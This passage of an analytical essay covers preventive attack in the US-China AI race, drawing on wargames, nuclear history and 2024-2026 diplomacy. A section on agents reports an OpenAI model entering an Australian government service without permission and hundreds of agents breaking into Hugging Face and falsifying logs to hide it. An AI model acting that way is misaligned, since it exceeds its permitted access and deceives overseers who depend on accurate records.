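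The game models predict this result, but it doesn't prove that the beliefs caused the recommendations. Players who already distrusted China might have been more likely both to believe that AGI would be decisive and to recommend a hard line. Giving similar groups different information about AGI would help show whether the beliefs themselves affect the recommendations.

Another exercise, Cyber Surprise, shows how a defensive step can provoke an attack. According to *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, an account in the newsletter Faster, Please!, RAND ran it six times in 2025, sometimes with former senior national security officials. In the scenario, American intelligence discovers that China has an AI system that can find and repair weaknesses in software. As China uses it to secure its networks, American spies start to lose access they have had for years. Over the following week, cyberattacks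 hit American industry, banks and telecommunications, as well as Taiwan. The evidence points to Beijing but isn't conclusive.

Many players argued for sabotaging the Chinese system or using the remaining access to Chinese networks before it disappeared. Some suggested trying to steal the model. Several described the choice as "use it or lose it". They feared a lasting shift in the balance of power, and some thought this justified risking retaliation.

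Cyber Surprise is imperfect evidence about preventive attack because American companies are already under attack in the scenario. Some players may have wanted to retaliate or stop further damage rather than prevent a future Chinese advantage. The Chinese system is also far short of superintelligence.

RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) introduces Breakwater, a newer game about preventive attack. The game is designed to study when competitors, whether leading or trailing, would use cyberattacks, military force or other measures outside normal peacetime statecraft to slow a rival's AI. It is also meant to show how beliefs about the course and timing of AI development affect the risks players will take, and what makes the competition more or less stable. RAND describes its findings so far as initial observations and hypotheses from early plays, so they are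 more useful as ideas to test than as estimates of how likely an attack is.

### What players knew and whether they could talk

The three exercises with reported results gave players very different information about their rivals, and only one let them negotiate with a rival team.

| Exercise | Information about the rival's AI | Contact with the rival |
|---|---|---|
| **Intelligence Rising** | Public research, plus whatever spying uncovered | Direct negotiation between teams |
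| **Two Moonshots** | Intelligence reports of a programme with a 12-month target | No Chinese team |
| **Cyber Surprise** | Signs of a powerful system, but little reliable detail about it | No Chinese team |

Teams in Intelligence Rising attacked each other even though they could talk. Companies told governments how much they cared about safety but neglected it in private, and teams publicly criticised each other for things they were doing themselves. Players who had come to expect this had little reason to believe an offer of restraint made late in the game.

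In RAND's two exercises, the players could recommend a deal with China but couldn't find out whether a Chinese team would accept it. The results therefore show how willing they were to seek a deal, but not how likely the two countries were to reach one.

Better information didn't reliably prevent attacks. In one Intelligence Rising example, China attacks because it has discovered what Alphabet is building. In Cyber Surprise, players favoured sabotage even though they knew little about the Chinese system and couldn't rule out that an uncontrolled AI was behind the attacks. A red line would have helped them only if they could tell whether China had crossed it.

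### What the games can show

War games are useful for uncovering possibilities their designers overlooked. In RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), the game designer Yuna Wong describes an exercise in which China, the United States, Japan and South Korea all had autonomous weapons. Her team had wondered whether robots might destroy one another without anyone much caring. Instead, the fighting killed people, which made the crisis much more serious, and the machines escalated it in ways the human players hadn't expected and couldn't manage.

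A single game can show that a sequence of events is plausible enough for thoughtful people to follow. For instance, a trailing state might steal a model, the leader discover the theft, and both then rush to deploy. Officials who have seen this happen in a game can plan for it. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights On Artificial Intelligence Loss of Control Across Five Scenarios*, which covers 26 games, collects the capabilities and plans that players thought governments would need.

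War games can't show how often such a sequence would happen in reality, and a good war game need not predict anything. *Validity and Utility of Wargaming* (2017), a working group's report, lists four minimum conditions for a valid game: the sponsor's aims must be suited to a game, the players must follow the game's design, the reporting must be honest and complete, and the sponsor must accept the game as valid. A game could meet all four and still end differently from a real crisis.

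### How the design affects the result

The designers of a war game determine some of its results before anyone plays. In RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games*, China's attack on AI infrastructure is written into the scenario, so it isn't evidence that China would do this. The rules of Intelligence Rising have a subtler effect. They make companies outpace governments unless the governments act early, which partly explains the finding that governments usually reacted too late.

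The rules may also make attacks more common in the game than they would be among sceptical governments. Real leaders may hold back because they don't believe in transformative AI, but players have a chart with transformative AI at the top, so they know it is possible in the game.

The approaching end of a session can also make players reckless. The designer behind the newsletter Wargaming Weekly calls this "last turn mania" and has used dice to make the length of one of his games uncertain. Sessions of Intelligence Rising lasted four to five hours on average, and many of the attacks came near the end. Players may have launched some of them because they knew they wouldn't have to live with the consequences. But the effect isn't purely artificial, because a state that expects its rival to gain a decisive advantage may also believe it has one last chance to act.

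### Who played, and what they had to lose

Most Intelligence Rising groups had eight to 12 players, and at least 39 of the 43 games included people working in or training for AI development or governance. Five games were at conferences of the Effective Altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI. Twenty-one took place in Britain and seven in the United States, with none recorded in China.

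The players came mainly from Europe and the United States, and many were less comfortable playing Chinese leaders than Western ones. They still tended to portray China as more predictable than the United States and at least as careful about AI safety. That portrayal may be reasonable, but it reflects how Western players expect Beijing to behave. RAND's exercises leave a similar gap, because they show how Americans might react to a Chinese lead, whereas in 2026 China has to decide how to respond to an American one.

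More games would help only if the organisers changed one thing at a time. Even then, six games could easily fail to show a large effect. If the true attack rate were 60 percent for players who can't talk to their rival and 30 percent for players who can, then with three games of each kind there would still be a 35 percent chance that the groups able to talk attacked at least as often as the others.

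Even in a much larger experiment, players would risk nothing by ordering an attack. This may make them bolder than real leaders, who would have to consider their own cities and families. It could also make them calmer, because they aren't exhausted or afraid of losing power. Nobody knows which effect is stronger, so there is no simple way to correct the results for the lack of real danger.

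## What states did when a rival neared the bomb

Since 1945, national leaders whose cities were at risk have several times faced a similar decision over a rival's atomic bomb program. In the first case, the United States had the only atomic bombs, and the Soviet Union had to decide how to respond to a rival it couldn't yet match.

### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations for international control of atomic energy. A new authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of the work, from uranium mines to reactors, and could inspect any country for secret activity. States that cheated would face punishment that no member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would give up its own bombs, but only in the plan's final phase, once the controls were working.

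Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would first ban the bomb and destroy existing stocks within three months, and controls would come later. Since only the United States had any bombs, it would have disarmed before anyone could check whether Soviet scientists had stopped working on one.

Moscow had several reasons to refuse the American version. Inspectors would have mapped Soviet industry while the United States still had atomic bombs it could use against it. Giving up the veto meant letting the UN's pro-American majority decide on punishments. And if the arrangement collapsed, the Americans would still have the experience of building a bomb, while the Soviet Union would have lost years of work. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it couldn't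 work without Soviet consent.

Historians disagree about whether Stalin would have accepted any terms. He had ordered a crash programme in August 1945, and spies had already given his scientists a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. The Soviet Union continued its programme and its spying while it negotiated, and it tested a close copy of the American bomb in August 1949. It had no practical way to attack American nuclear plants.

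The AI halt that Scher and colleagues propose would avoid part of this problem if it came early enough, because neither country would have to trust the other to give up a weapon it already held.

### Why Washington did not use its monopoly

Some Americans wanted to act before the Soviet Union caught up. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, wrote in early 1946 that if the United States were ruthlessly realistic, it would destroy any unfriendly country's ability to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat. In 1950, after the Soviet test, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews publicly suggested starting a war to compel peace. The Truman administration disowned his speech, and the Air Force suspended the head of its Air War College for making similar remarks. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* notes that members of the American elite called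 for strikes during the 1950s, when the Soviet Union already had nuclear weapons.

A preventive war would have been much harder than its supporters implied. The United States had about nine bombs in mid-1946 and 13 a year later. In May 1949 a committee of American officers estimated that the planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would cut the country's industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent. They did not expect the attack to make the Soviet Union surrender or to stop its army from overrunning parts of Western Europe. The Soviet Union could therefore have retaliated severely even without an atomic bomb.

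American intelligence also misjudged when the Soviet Union would get the bomb. On 20 September 1949, three weeks after the first Soviet test, the CIA still gave mid-1953 as the most probable time for the first Soviet bomb. An attack timed by that estimate would have come years too late to prevent the test.

Truman's officials also found a surprise attack morally repugnant and doubted that the public or the allies would support one. It is hard to tell which reason mattered most, because they all favored restraint.

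### China, 1961 to 1964

The American government planned much more concretely for an attack on China. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified documents to show that the government drew up plans for air attacks, discussed sabotage with Taiwan and repeatedly approached Moscow. The documents contradict the later claim by McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, that officials had only talked about an attack.

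In January 1963 Bundy told the director of the CIA that Kennedy thought a nuclear China would upset world politics so badly that it would be intolerable. That April the Joint Chiefs of Staff listed ways to pressure Beijing, including sabotage by Taiwanese forces, a naval blockade, conventional bombing, a South Korean invasion of North Korea and the use of a tactical nuclear weapon. The acting chairman, General Curtis LeMay, nevertheless called overt force unrealistic because China might retaliate, and even if it signed a nuclear test ban under pressure, it might not comply. He thought Soviet cooperation could determine whether the dispute escalated or China quickly gave in.

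In July 1963 Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether Nikita Khrushchev would act against China's nuclear programme or accept American action. Kennedy had some reason for hope, because the Soviet Union had fallen out with China and stopped helping the programme. Khrushchev agreed to a limited test ban but wouldn't discuss an attack. He said China would become more restrained once it had the bomb, because the countries without one shouted the loudest. He also couldn't easily be seen plotting with Washington against another communist state.

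Kennedy then considered help from Taiwan. In September Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader, proposed a commando raid. Kennedy asked whether 300 to 500 men could fly to the nuclear plant at Baotou without being shot down, and warned against another operation that, like the Bay of Pigs, was based on hope. In December the Joint Chiefs completed a plan for conventional air attacks. It required so many flights that they suggested studying a nuclear attack instead.

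Robert Johnson, an East Asia specialist at the State Department, questioned whether acting against China's nuclear program was worthwhile. He argued in 1963 that a Chinese bomb wouldn't alter the balance of power, because the United States could devastate China and China couldn't reach the United States. In April 1964 he wrote that an attack might miss undiscovered sites and would delay the program by perhaps four or five years. He thought China would probably rebuild underground, with better air defences, and might strike Taiwan or American bases. He accepted that an attack would remove India's immediate reason to build a bomb, and perhaps Japan's. He considered covert sabotage the most politically feasible option, but only if the United States could hide its role.

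On 15 September 1964, President Lyndon Johnson accepted his advisers' recommendation to let China test a bomb rather than attack without provocation. They left open the possibility of striking if war broke out for some other reason, and wanted to approach Moscow once more. Ten days later, the Soviet ambassador told Bundy that his government took a Chinese bomb for granted. China tested one on 16 October. Johnson was campaigning for election on a platform of peace when he made the decision, but Burr and Richelson think it is impossible to know how much this influenced him.

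The Americans had good photographs but misread them. Analysts assumed that China would use plutonium, as earlier nuclear powers had, and mistook Baotou for a plutonium reactor. It actually made a uranium compound for enrichment. Officials judged that the enrichment plant at Lanzhou was too small to produce bomb-grade uranium, but it did so in January 1964. In late August the CIA predicted that China would not test until after the end of the year, and the day before the test it said only that one would come within six to eight months. A successful raid on Baotou would have damaged the programme without destroying Lanzhou, the most important plant.

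Burr and Richelson conclude that a US attack on China's nuclear program would have done far more harm than good, since China stayed as cautious as Robert Johnson of the State Department had predicted. Fear of further proliferation was better founded, because India tested a nuclear device in 1974.

In 1969, during fighting on its border with China, the Soviet Union threatened to attack China's nuclear facilities. China already had the bomb by then, and the Soviet Union didn't carry out the threat.

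### How often states have attacked nuclear programmes

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, by Fuhrmann and Kreps, collects the cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. Fuhrmann's survey of the history describes more than a dozen attacks since 1941 on states without nuclear weapons. His examples up to 2000 involve the programmes of ten countries.

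| Country with the programme | Attacked by | Attack considered or urged by |
|---|---|---|
| **Germany** | Britain and its allies, 1942–44, in occupied Norway | |
| **Iraq** | Iran, 1980; Israel, 1981; United States, 1991, 1993 and 1998 (with Britain) | |
| **Iran** | Iraq, from 1984 | |
| **Israel** | Iraq, 1991 (its missiles missed) | Egypt, 1967; Libya, 1981 |
| **Soviet Union** | | Some Americans, 1950s |
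| **China** | | United States, early 1960s; Soviet Union, 1969 |
| **South Africa** | | Soviet Union, 1970s |
| **Pakistan** | | India, 1982–87 |
| **India** | | Pakistan, 1984 |
| **North Korea** | | South Korea, 1991; United States, 1994 |

Other states struck, or tried to strike, the nuclear programmes of four of the ten countries in the table. Those in Germany, Iran and Israel came under attack only during wider wars. Iraq is the only one of the ten whose programme was bombed by a state it was not already fighting in a major war. Syria is not in the table, but Israel bombed a reactor there in 2007, also outside a major war, and destroyed it before it began operating.

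Fuhrmann and Kreps find that states are more likely to attack a rival if they think it might use nuclear weapons or become more aggressive. They fear this more when the two countries have a history of violent conflict, when the two have opposing foreign policies, or when the rival's government is highly autocratic. Algeria was hostile to Israel and may have wanted a bomb, but the two had never fought a major war, and Israel did not attack Algeria's reactors.

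These factors are a poor guide to the AI race, because ten programmes, several of them in one region, provide little basis for predicting what two superpowers will do. At most, the factors might suggest that Washington is more likely to attack than Beijing, since the United States and China fought each other in Korea and China is the more autocratic.

Fuhrmann and Kreps also challenge the view that the prospect of retaliation or international condemnation deters attackers. This seems to conflict with the table, in which stronger targets mostly escaped attack. The discrepancy may be partly because their data include attacks that leaders considered but abandoned. Indira Gandhi approved a strike on a Pakistani enrichment plant and called it off at the last minute. Her approval is evidence that a threatened leader will plan an attack despite the risks, but the risks may still have stopped her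 from carrying it out. Fuhrmann writes that the expected military consequences helped dissuade Washington from bombing China and North Korea.

Condemnation seems a weaker restraint. George W. Bush refused an Israeli request to bomb the Syrian reactor because he expected "severe blowback". Israel bombed it anyway, and few leaders objected.

### The disputed success at Osirak

Israel's attack on Iraq in June 1981 is the usual example of a preventive strike that worked. Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied research reactor near Baghdad. Fuhrmann reports that the raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Prime Minister Menachem Begin said that Saddam Hussein would otherwise have built several bombs and caused another Holocaust. Iraq couldn't retaliate effectively, partly because it was fighting Iran.

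The reactor was under international safeguards, and Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* argues that it was poorly suited to producing plutonium. If so, the raid removed a less immediate danger than Begin believed.

Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* uses new Iraqi sources and reaches a more mixed verdict. The raid forced Iraq to use a slower, more difficult method of making bomb material, but it also led Iraq to start a covert weapons programme. Though grossly inefficient, the programme brought Iraq to the threshold of a nuclear weapon within ten years.

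Iraq failed to build a bomb because it invaded Kuwait and lost the Gulf War of 1991. American bombing and later inspections destroyed or dismantled much of what it had built. The bombing missed some facilities because the United States didn't know where they were or even that they existed. People who credit the 1981 Osirak raid with preventing an Iraqi bomb are therefore giving it some of the credit that belongs to the war, which nobody could have planned on in 1981.

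Without the attack, Iraq might still have eventually used the reactor for weapons and got a bomb sooner. There is stronger evidence that the attack changed Iraq's intentions than that it delayed an Iraqi bomb by any particular number of years. An attack on an AI laboratory could have a similar effect if the target's government had left development to private companies and took it over in response.

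### Stuxnet and covert delay

Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Iran's enrichment plant in Natanz without an air raid. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither has officially admitted responsibility. The worm reached the plant's industrial controllers and changed the speed of the centrifuges, which spin uranium gas to separate its isotopes. It showed the operators normal readings while it did this, so they had trouble finding out why the centrifuges were failing.

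Iran removed about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges in late 2009 and early 2010. Estimates of the delay range from a few months to about two years. Output soon recovered, and by 2013 Iran had installed about 19,000 centrifuges. The Stuxnet worm had also spread to computers around the world, where researchers analyzed it, so its makers couldn't expect to use it again unnoticed.

Iran didn't start a war over Stuxnet. Many analysts think it responded with cyberattacks of its own, and American prosecutors later charged seven Iranians over attacks on banks. The episode suggests that a state can secretly cause modest damage without provoking an armed response, but it gives less reason to think such damage will stop a determined government. An AI project might also be harder to sabotage this way, because its engineers would already know about Stuxnet.

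In 2015 Iran agreed to limit uranium enrichment to 3.67 percent and accept extensive inspections in return for relief from sanctions. Stuxnet may have gained some time for the negotiations, but sanctions probably did more to bring about the deal. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran later enriched far above the limit.

### Iran since June 2025

Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear facilities during a 12-day war in June 2025. Before the strikes, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for around ten bombs if enriched further. President Trump said the attacks had "obliterated" the programme. Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the campaign destroyed or badly damaged all of Iran's enrichment plants except one at Isfahan, which Iran had declared to the International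 Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 2025 but never let the agency inspect.

Eight months later the two countries attacked again. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* dates the start of the new war to 28 February 2026 and reports that it too included strikes on nuclear facilities. According to Tuoi Tre News' *Amazon cloud unit's data centers in UAE, Bahrain damaged in drone strikes* (2026), the opening attacks killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and Iran responded with drone and missile attacks on the Gulf states. Iran also closed the Strait of Hormuz, a response Fuhrmann had warned about years before. A state without nuclear weapons again proved able to do serious harm, but that prospect had not prevented the attack.

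The most intense fighting ended in April, but outsiders still don't know what remains of the programme. Before June 2025, inspectors visited Iranian facilities almost every day. According to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, the IAEA said in November 2026 that it could not verify the location or condition of the highly enriched uranium, or of more than eight tonnes of less enriched material. The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* reports that Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, said in June that there was a "widespread impression" that the highly enriched stock was still near the Isfahan plant.

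In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council, and inspectors visited only the Bushehr power plant. Iran accuses its enemies of using the agency's legal authority as cover for military strikes, and argues that it doesn't have to accept full monitoring while the United States threatens it. The Business Times notes that both rounds of attacks followed IAEA findings. On 12 November Trump suggested that he no longer needed a deal. A week later the United States, Britain, France and Germany demanded that Iran restore inspectors' access, according to Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* (2026).

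The strikes probably set back Iran's ability to enrich more uranium considerably, but they also left its enemies much less certain about the uranium it already had. The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* warned that strikes can halt a programme for a time but may drive it underground and give the attacker a false sense of security. Hendrycks and Khoja cite American action against Iran as a precedent for disabling AI projects, but after such an attack the surviving researchers would probably work somewhere harder to detect.

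### Waiting until the bomb seems close

A state watching a rival's nuclear programme has reasons to delay an attack, since the programme may fail by itself and an early strike could start a war over a danger that is still years away. *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) models one state developing a bomb while another gets imperfect information about its progress. In the model, if the two can't agree on a deal, the second state waits until the bomb seems imminent and then attacks.

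Much then depends on luck, because the programme may advance sooner than expected or the watching state may take too long to discover that it has. In the model, this can lead to surprise bombs, crises over suspected progress, and mistaken wars against programmes that were not close to success. The first Soviet test in 1949 and the first Chinese test in 1964 surprised American analysts, and in 2003 the United States invaded Iraq over weapons programmes that no longer existed.

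A simplified example with invented numbers shows why the length of the final stage matters. Suppose a programme has entered its last stage, and each year the watching state has a 60 percent chance of discovering this and attacking in time. If it doesn't, the programme has a 30 percent chance of producing a bomb that year. The bomb then comes as a surprise in about 17 percent of cases. If the last stage is so short that the yearly chance of success is 90 percent, that figure rises to about 38 percent, even though the yearly chance of detection is the same.

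A government that expected such a short final stage could protect itself only by attacking earlier. The evidence would be weaker then, so the government would attack more programmes that would have failed anyway. An intelligence recursion could make this problem extreme if it took weeks instead of the years nuclear programmes have usually needed.

Better intelligence or a better ability to strike won't always help. Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives*, which summarises the model, explains that measures meant to discourage one country from seeking a bomb may encourage another. This could happen if a state that is confident it can strike at the last moment leaves a programme alone for longer, giving it more time to produce a surprise.

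Bas and Coe also find that deals to avoid an attack are most likely when a programme is rudimentary or seems close to success, and less likely in between. A late deal has to be more generous, because the state seeking the bomb is giving up more, but the threat behind it is also stronger. Breaking it could bring an immediate attack rather than the sanctions that might follow from breaking an early deal. A state that expects a generous late offer may therefore reject an early one and keep working on the bomb.

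North Korea's 1994 agreement with the United States fits this account fairly well. Defence Secretary William Perry later said that, before the deal, Washington had been prepared to risk war to stop the North's nuclear programme. The agreement broke down within a decade, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006.

If a country leading in AI held out for a generous deal at a late stage, it would risk its rival not recognising that stage until it had passed.

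### Data centres in the Gulf war

On 1 March 2026, as Iran retaliated against the Gulf states, drones damaged three data centres belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing division. AWS said that drones "directly struck" two sites in the United Arab Emirates and that another landed near a third, in Bahrain (Fortune, 2026). The company reported structural damage and disrupted power. It expected a long recovery, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026).

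Cloud companies divide a region into separate zones so that customers can keep working if one fails. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* reports that the attack put two of the three zones in the Emirates out of action. A few drones had defeated much of this protection, and banks, payment services and delivery apps across the region suffered outages.

Kahn (2026), in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, explains why data centers are easy to disable. Fences and cameras protect them from intruders on the ground, but their cooling units, generators and turbines stand outside. An attacker can take a site offline by destroying some of the chillers, without hitting the computers.

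This supports the claim that data centres are physically fragile, but it is weaker evidence that an attacker could end a major AI project. The sites were within range of a country already at war, and they ran ordinary commercial services. A leading AI developer could have copies of its model elsewhere, and a Chinese attack on data centres in the United States would be a far larger operation than an Iranian attack across the Gulf.

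Iran's motive is uncertain. The Iranian news agency Fars said Iran had deliberately targeted the site in Bahrain to identify the role of such centres in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence work. AWS wouldn't comment. By the company's account, Bahrain was the one site the drones did not hit directly, so Fars may have presented a near miss as deliberate. The claim is still plausible, because the American military uses AWS, including to run Anthropic's model Claude for some intelligence work. It isn't known whether the attack disrupted the military's use of AWS.

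Even if Fars was right, Iran was trying to weaken an enemy that was already bombing it. Stopping a rival from building a more powerful AI is a different aim, and nothing in these reports suggests that Iran had superintelligence in mind.

### How far the nuclear cases apply

In most peacetime cases, the state that attacked or considered attacking was stronger than its target. A trailing state that wanted to stop superintelligence would have to attack a country that was ahead of it. The Soviet Union was closer to that position between 1945 and 1949, and it responded by racing to build its own bomb, spying and refusing a deal. But it had almost no means of attacking American laboratories, whereas Chinese hackers could try to do so today.

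The target's ability to retaliate helps explain why the United States and the Soviet Union left China alone, and why India did not bomb Pakistan. Both sides of the AI race have nuclear weapons, so the record suggests that open attack between them is unlikely. It gives less reason to rule out covert sabotage, which Iran endured without going to war. By RAND's reasoning, preventive action could be worthwhile despite its limited chance of success because its downsides are small.

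States were more tempted to attack facilities they could see. Israel had to destroy only one reactor in Iraq and one in Syria, while a serious attack on Iran had to cover several sites. Large data centres are as visible as reactors, but their purpose is harder to judge.

The greatest difference may be in the consequences of waiting too long. The Soviet Union ended the American nuclear monopoly after four years, and when China tested its bomb, the United States still had overwhelming nuclear superiority and could deter an attack. If superintelligence gave its owner a decisive advantage, a rival that acted too late might never catch up. Leaders who believed this could accept risks that Truman and Johnson refused.

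Leaders might misjudge the danger of a rival's superintelligence, as Kennedy misjudged the danger of a Chinese bomb. He considered the bomb intolerable before anyone had given him a careful study of what China could do with it. Robert Johnson's analysis reassured officials partly because it dealt with a weapon they already understood and a government they could hope to deter. A similar paper would be much harder to write about a superintelligence that its own developers might not control.

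## What the United States and China have done, 2024 to 2026

The United States and China have some experience of dealing with a gap in AI, although the gap is a matter of months and their systems are far short of superintelligence. Their officials have discussed the dangers of AI on and off since 2024. In that time the US government has kept the best chips from China and accused Chinese groups of copying American models.

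### Geneva and Peru

When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met near San Francisco in November 2023, Xi seemed serious about an emergency line for AI, according to the Los Angeles Times. The leaders authorised talks, and a large American delegation went to Geneva in 2024 with high hopes. Four people who attended told the newspaper that the Chinese officials dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and soon turned to export controls, which Beijing regards as an attempt to hold China back. The talks ended without an agreement.

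Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, thinks Chinese officials assume that any American proposal to limit a capability is a trap. They have some reason to, because a limit agreed while one country is ahead tends to preserve its lead. The Soviet Union had a similar complaint about the Baruch Plan. The Americans had also come to Geneva to discuss loss of control, but only they seemed to fear it. In the game models, mutual restraint is attractive because both sides share that fear.

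In November 2024, at a summit in Peru, Biden and Xi reached an understanding about AI and nuclear weapons. The Los Angeles Times describes it as a promise to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* ("An algorithm must not decide on life and death"), on the Czech site Centrum.cz, describes it more narrowly, as an understanding that people must decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Under the narrower version, AI could still sort radar data or recommend targets.

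Neither government had much reason to refuse the understanding, or to cheat on it later, because a state that let a machine launch its missiles would endanger itself. The understanding therefore didn't need inspectors, but it is also weak evidence that the two could agree on limits that either would be tempted to break. Sullivan still valued it as proof that they could agree on something about AI. He urged the incoming Trump team to continue the talks, but says the team didn't seem particularly interested.

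### The alarm over Claude Mythos

That changed in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic held back Claude Mythos, a new model it considered too dangerous to release widely. People in industry and government saw Mythos as an unprecedented cyberweapon that could break into government databases, banks and hospitals. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that alarm in both capitals had prompted quiet discussions about reviving the emergency line before President Trump's state visit to China in May. One senior official said the White House wanted a channel but had not decided how formal it should be.

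Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, said just before the visit that almost no American policymakers wanted formal talks with China on governing AI, because they saw AI as a winner-takes-all race. The two governments did not agree to set up a channel until September, whatever their leaders said about AI in May.

With Mythos, China faced a powerful model that its developer, Anthropic, would not release. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden and took part in the Geneva talks, said the model had impressed many Chinese technologists "to the point of despair". Some heads of Chinese laboratories had said they might never catch up with American competitors. Beijing's visible response was interest in a hotline. But China wasn't facing a bid for dominance, and it had a good idea of what the model could do because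 Anthropic had announced it.

### Agents inside other people's systems

In June, during an internal OpenAI training and evaluation exercise, one of the company's models entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service without permission. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). In July, nearly 700 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and falsified logs to try to hide it, according to the American broadcaster VOA.

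Neither incident involved China, but a similar one easily could. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked what would happen if stray agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. He saw no clear way for either government to assure the other that the intrusion wasn't a deliberate attack.

This problem affects sabotage too. A state that finds foreign agents in its data centres may mistake an accident for the first step up the escalation ladder. A saboteur can also claim that a company lost control of its software, which is a believable excuse after the summer of 2026.

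### The September agreement

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng discussed AI in New York shortly before Xi's visit to Washington on 24 September. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, writes that the Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. The White House then announced that the two countries had agreed at the summit to hold a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange by November, and to set up a channel for reporting incidents.

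The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" as a term for AI of any kind, so the dialogue's name doesn't mean that either government thinks AI vastly better than humans is close.

The agreement commits the two governments to exchange views on risks and benefits and to create a channel for sending warnings. It does not address how powerful their AI systems may become. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out at the time, in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, that it also did not define an incident. By mid-November neither government had publicly said who would staff the channel or what the recipient of a warning should do.

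The dialogue is part of the trade negotiations. China's commerce ministry called the New York session the first AI dialogue and said it was held under the two countries' economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). On 8 October a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry when the new body would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. The spokeswoman told him to ask the responsible department, according to 华尔街见闻's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*, a Chinese financial news report.

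This arrangement helps both sides because Bessent and He meet often and can speak for their leaders. It also lets China, which wanted to talk about export controls in Geneva, discuss AI safety with the officials who negotiate over trade. But either side could use safety as leverage in trade talks, and a quarrel over tariffs could interrupt the safety talks, which both countries need most when relations are bad. Military officers talk through a separate channel. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two countries also agreed in September to speed up work on military crisis communications, and their armed forces held a working group on the subject in Washington on 2 and 3 November.

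### Notice of accidents and restraint on development

A warning channel can prevent an accidental war without slowing AI. Suppose China finds an American company's AI agents inside one of its networks, and that 30 of every 100 such intrusions are deliberate attacks and the other 70 are accidents. American officials report 80 percent of the accidents, and they falsely report 20 percent of the attacks as accidents. For every 100 intrusions, China then receives 62 notices, six of them false, so a notice lowers the chance that an intrusion is an attack from 30 percent to about 10 percent.

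If nobody reports an intrusion, however, the chance that it was an attack rises to 63 percent, because 24 of the 38 unreported intrusions are attacks. Without a channel, China could have inferred nothing from silence. The channel therefore works well only if governments learn about accidents quickly, and they may not. Agents that falsify logs, as those at Hugging Face did, could keep even their own developer from noticing an intrusion in time to report it.

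Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy quoted by VOA, said both governments would first have to require their own AI companies to report serious incidents. They would then need to agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and probably need technical staff to run the system. He expected one trigger to be an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested a higher threshold, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. With a low threshold, each side would get practice using the channel but would also reveal more to its rival about what the leading systems can do. Triolo thought the channel's survival would depend on how well it protected sensitive information.

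None of this restrains development. A company could train a far more capable system and comply fully, as long as it reported every accident. Warnings might still make restraint easier later. If American officials had to tell Beijing every few months that another model had escaped its testing environment, Chinese leaders might stop treating loss of control as a theoretical problem. They might also conclude that the Americans were both ahead and careless, which could strengthen the case for interfering with American projects.

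### Shenzhen and the November exchange

On 10 November Bessent said he hoped the two sides would use the next talks to share best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing practices would leave each country free to release any model it chose, but it would bear more directly on AI development than anything agreed in September. EconoTimes notes that China's public summary listed neither topic.

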